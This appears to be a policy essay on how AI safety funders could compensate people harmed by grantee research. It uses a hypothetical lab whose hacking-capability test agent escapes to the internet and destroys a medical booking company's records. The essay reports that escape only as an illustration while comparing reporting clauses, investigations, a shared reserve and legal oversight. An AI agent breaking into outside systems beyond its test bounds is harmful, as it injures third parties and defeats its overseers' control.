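The foundation with $500 million also promises $2 million, in four instalments of $500,000, to a nonprofit AI research laboratory that has almost no other assets. The laboratory tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps) can hack into computers.

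In the eighth month, after two instalments, an engineer mistakenly connects a test to the internet. The agent breaks into a company that handles bookings for medical clinics and destroys its records, which costs the company $3 million. The laboratory has $300,000 of the grant left.

Two months later, criminals use a similar technique to do $40 million of damage to a dozen other businesses. The laboratory had published its testing software, but nobody can tell whether the criminals used it.

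A good arrangement would let these victims start the process themselves and would compensate them. It would be useful even while the cause of the $40 million loss was uncertain, and would not fail completely if the damage exceeded $500 million. It also would not scare the foundation away from valuable safety testing.

### Incident reports and stopping the work

The foundation can require the laboratory to report within 24 hours if an agent contacts any computer outside the test network, and to stop the tests until somebody has found the fault. This rule doesn't require proof of damage and, unlike the NIH's condition for EcoHealth, sets a clear deadline.

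The laboratory needs a reason to comply. Suppose that reporting the breach would cost it the remaining $1 million of the grant, while there is only a 40 per cent chance that anyone would discover it otherwise. If the laboratory thinks only about money, it will keep quiet, because the expected cost of hiding the breach is

0.4 × $1 million = $400,000.

Suppose instead that an honest report leads to a pause that costs the laboratory $100,000, and that the laboratory loses the rest of the grant only if it hides a breach. Reporting now costs a quarter as much. The foundation should therefore promise not to cancel a grant merely because the laboratory reports an accident, but it must keep the right to cancel if the laboratory was reckless.

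The laboratory should also have to tell the booking company, which might otherwise take weeks to work out who had attacked it. A contract can give outsiders the right to enforce a promise made for their benefit, so the foundation could let victims enforce the promise to notify them. Few funders will like the idea, but telling people they have been hacked is a small burden for an honest laboratory.

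Such clauses cost little and might prevent a second accident. They don't pay for the first one.

### Who should get the unspent money?

Foundations commonly reserve the right to take back unspent grant money. Here that would make things worse for the booking company, because if the foundation recovers the $300,000, the laboratory will have almost nothing left for the company to claim.

The grant agreement could instead send unspent money to people whom the project injured. Adding the two instalments that the foundation has not yet paid, this would come to

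$300,000 + $1 million = $1.3 million,

or 43 per cent of the company's loss. The foundation would spend no more than it had promised to spend anyway. It would lose the rest of the research, and the laboratory's staff might lose their jobs, so it should use this clause only after a serious injury. Its lawyers would also have to check that US tax law lets a private foundation pay a business in this way.

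If the foundation had already paid the last instalment and the laboratory had spent it, there would be no money to redirect. The clause also doesn't help the dozen businesses unless the agreement specifies what happens when the cause is uncertain.

### Investigations and complaints

An investigator could read the laboratory's logs, compare its published software with what the criminals left behind, and perhaps conclude that there was a 20 per cent chance the criminals had used the software. The foundation should require the laboratory to keep its logs and hand them over on request, because the NIH found it hard to collect laboratory records after funding had stopped. The investigator's report should be public, except for details that would help future attackers.

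The weakness is that the foundation decides whether there will be an investigation. It could instead agree that any breach of an outside system triggers one, and let another organisation appoint the investigator. This would also protect the foundation, because the public would have more reason to believe a report that cleared it.

A complaints office would let victims start the process themselves. The businesses may know only that somebody attacked them, but an office with access to grant agreements and laboratory logs could find out more. It should be able to order payments up to a fixed limit, because an office that can only recommend compensation may obtain very little, as the World Bank's experience with the Bridge schools shows.

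The funders could share such an office, since it would make no sense for Manifund's single employee to run one. They may give $1.8 billion in 2026, and 0.1% of that, $1.8 million a year, should pay for a small staff. The office would need a rule about who can complain. Anyone could say that a grant to OpenAI or Epoch had endangered them by speeding up AI, and an office that investigated every such complaint would have no time for others. It could require complainants to show either a specific injury or evidence that the funder had broken one of its own published rules, which would exclude most complaints about acceleration. Funders could still publish reviews of those grants, as Open Philanthropy planned to do for its grant to OpenAI, but an office for injured people is the wrong place to settle whether AI is advancing too quickly.

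### A shared reserve

If the same funders put one per cent of their grants into a common reserve, they would collect about $18 million a year. The foundation would contribute $20,000 for the $2 million grant, which is unlikely to deter it from funding a project it believes in.

The reserve could pay the booking company without asking whether the foundation had been careless. It could also pay when the cause is uncertain, in proportion to the probability. If the investigator puts the chance that the criminals used the laboratory's software at 20 per cent, the dozen businesses would share

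0.20 × $40 million = $8 million.

Over many such cases, the reserve would pay roughly for the harm its members' grantees had caused, provided the estimates were sound. The businesses would get some compensation, and the funders would have no reason to hope the evidence stayed unclear. The arrangement will seem odd to anyone used to courts, which normally award everything or nothing, because the reserve would probably be paying the businesses for somebody else's crime.

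Funders could fairly object that $18 million a year would pay for nine more grants of $2 million. They could stop contributing once the reserve reached, say, $50 million, and start again after a payment from it. A flat charge also gives nobody a reason to be careful, so funders should contribute less for grants to laboratories that keep their tests off the internet.

Neither the reserve nor private insurance could cover the worst disasters. Five years of contributions would total $90 million, less than 1% of a $10 billion loss.

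### Retroactive funding with penalties

Under retroactive funding, someone other than the original funder pays for a project after seeing what it achieved. Investors can back a project early in the hope of this later payment. The approach is attractive because people can judge results more easily than promises.

Without penalties, however, the scheme rewards dangerous gambles. Suppose a project has an even chance of preventing $10 million of harm or causing $20 million. On average it does $5 million of harm. If the later funder pays 10 per cent of any benefit and nothing otherwise, the project's backers can expect

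0.5 × $1 million = $500,000.

They would gladly spend $300,000 on a project that the world would be better off without. If they also had to pay 10 per cent of any harm, their expected return would be

(0.5 × $1 million) − (0.5 × $2 million) = −$500,000,

and they would stay away.

The penalty works only if someone can collect it. Backers with no money would keep the prize if the grant went well and go bankrupt if it caused harm, so they would have to deposit $2 million at the start. Rich backers could afford this, but a new researcher with a good idea and no rich friends could not, so the scheme would lose some of the grants that philanthropy is best at making. The deposit also caps the penalty, so a bigger disaster would cost the backers no more.

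People would also have to agree on what the project had achieved. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, one person thought the grant to OpenAI was quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made, while another, writing during OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023, saw a substantial probability that it had been a "really major blunder". A later funder would pay a large reward or demand a large penalty depending on which view it accepted. Retroactive funding works much better for accidents with measurable damage, such as the attack on the booking company, than for arguments about the pace of AI. Even then, the company would receive nothing unless the rules required the penalty to go to the victims.

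### State attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. They can demand records, sue directors who misuse charitable money and sometimes have them removed. An injured outsider usually has no right to do any of this, though she can ask the attorney general to act.

In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure and secured commitments on safety and the nonprofit's control. They had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object. But the foundation in the example needs nobody's permission to make a $2 million grant, and a grant for a charitable purpose is normally not a misuse of charitable money, even if it is unlucky or foolish.

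Even if an attorney general won, the money would usually go back to charity. Penalties under California's AI law, which only the attorney general can enforce, go to the state. Most attorneys general are also elected, and one who disliked a foundation's politics could use an accident as an excuse to investigate all its work. Attorneys general are most useful as a check on a funder that lies about its grants or hides what happened, and as overseers of the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors they have already negotiated with.

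### The mechanisms compared

The table assumes the better version of each mechanism, for example an investigation that starts automatically.

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Does money reach the injured? | If the cause is uncertain | If the harm exceeds the funder's assets | Good grants deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and stop clauses | Grantee or funder; victims if the contract allows | No | Works, because a breach is enough | Can still limit the damage | Very few |
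| Redirecting unspent money | Funder; victims if the contract allows | Yes, up to what is left | Needs a rule agreed beforehand | Pays almost nothing | Few |
| Independent, published investigation | Automatic after a breach | No, but it gives them evidence | Most useful here | Still works | Few |
| Shared complaints office | Anyone with a specific injury | Yes, if it can order payment | Can investigate | Can investigate but not pay | Few, if it rejects vague complaints |
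| Shared reserve | Victims, through the complaints office | Yes, quickly | Pays in proportion to the probability | Pays a tiny fraction | Few at 1 per cent |
| Retroactive funding with penalties | The later funder | Only if the rules say so | Poor | Penalty stops at the deposit | Many by newcomers |
| Attorney general | The attorney general | Rarely | Can demand records | Can restrain the funder but not pay victims | Some unpopular ones |

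Suppose the foundation and its fellow funders adopt everything in the first five rows. The laboratory notices the breach, reports it the next morning and warns the booking company, which restores some of its systems before clinics open. The foundation pauses the grant. An investigator finds that nobody had checked the network settings, and the foundation ends the project and sends the remaining $1.3 million to the company. The reserve pays the other $1.7 million.

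When the criminals strike two months later, the dozen businesses apply to the complaints office. The investigator settles on 20 per cent, and the businesses share $8 million. The reserve has now paid out $9.7 million of its first year's $18 million. The foundation has paid the $2 million it always meant to pay and its $20,000 contribution, and nobody has had to prove that it owed a duty of care.

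If the agent had instead shut down power stations and done $10 billion of damage, the reserve and all of the foundation's assets together would cover about 5% of the losses. The early report might have limited the damage, and the investigation would still be worth doing. But only a government could compensate most of the victims, and it would be better to decide before such an accident how much of that compensation AI funders should contribute.
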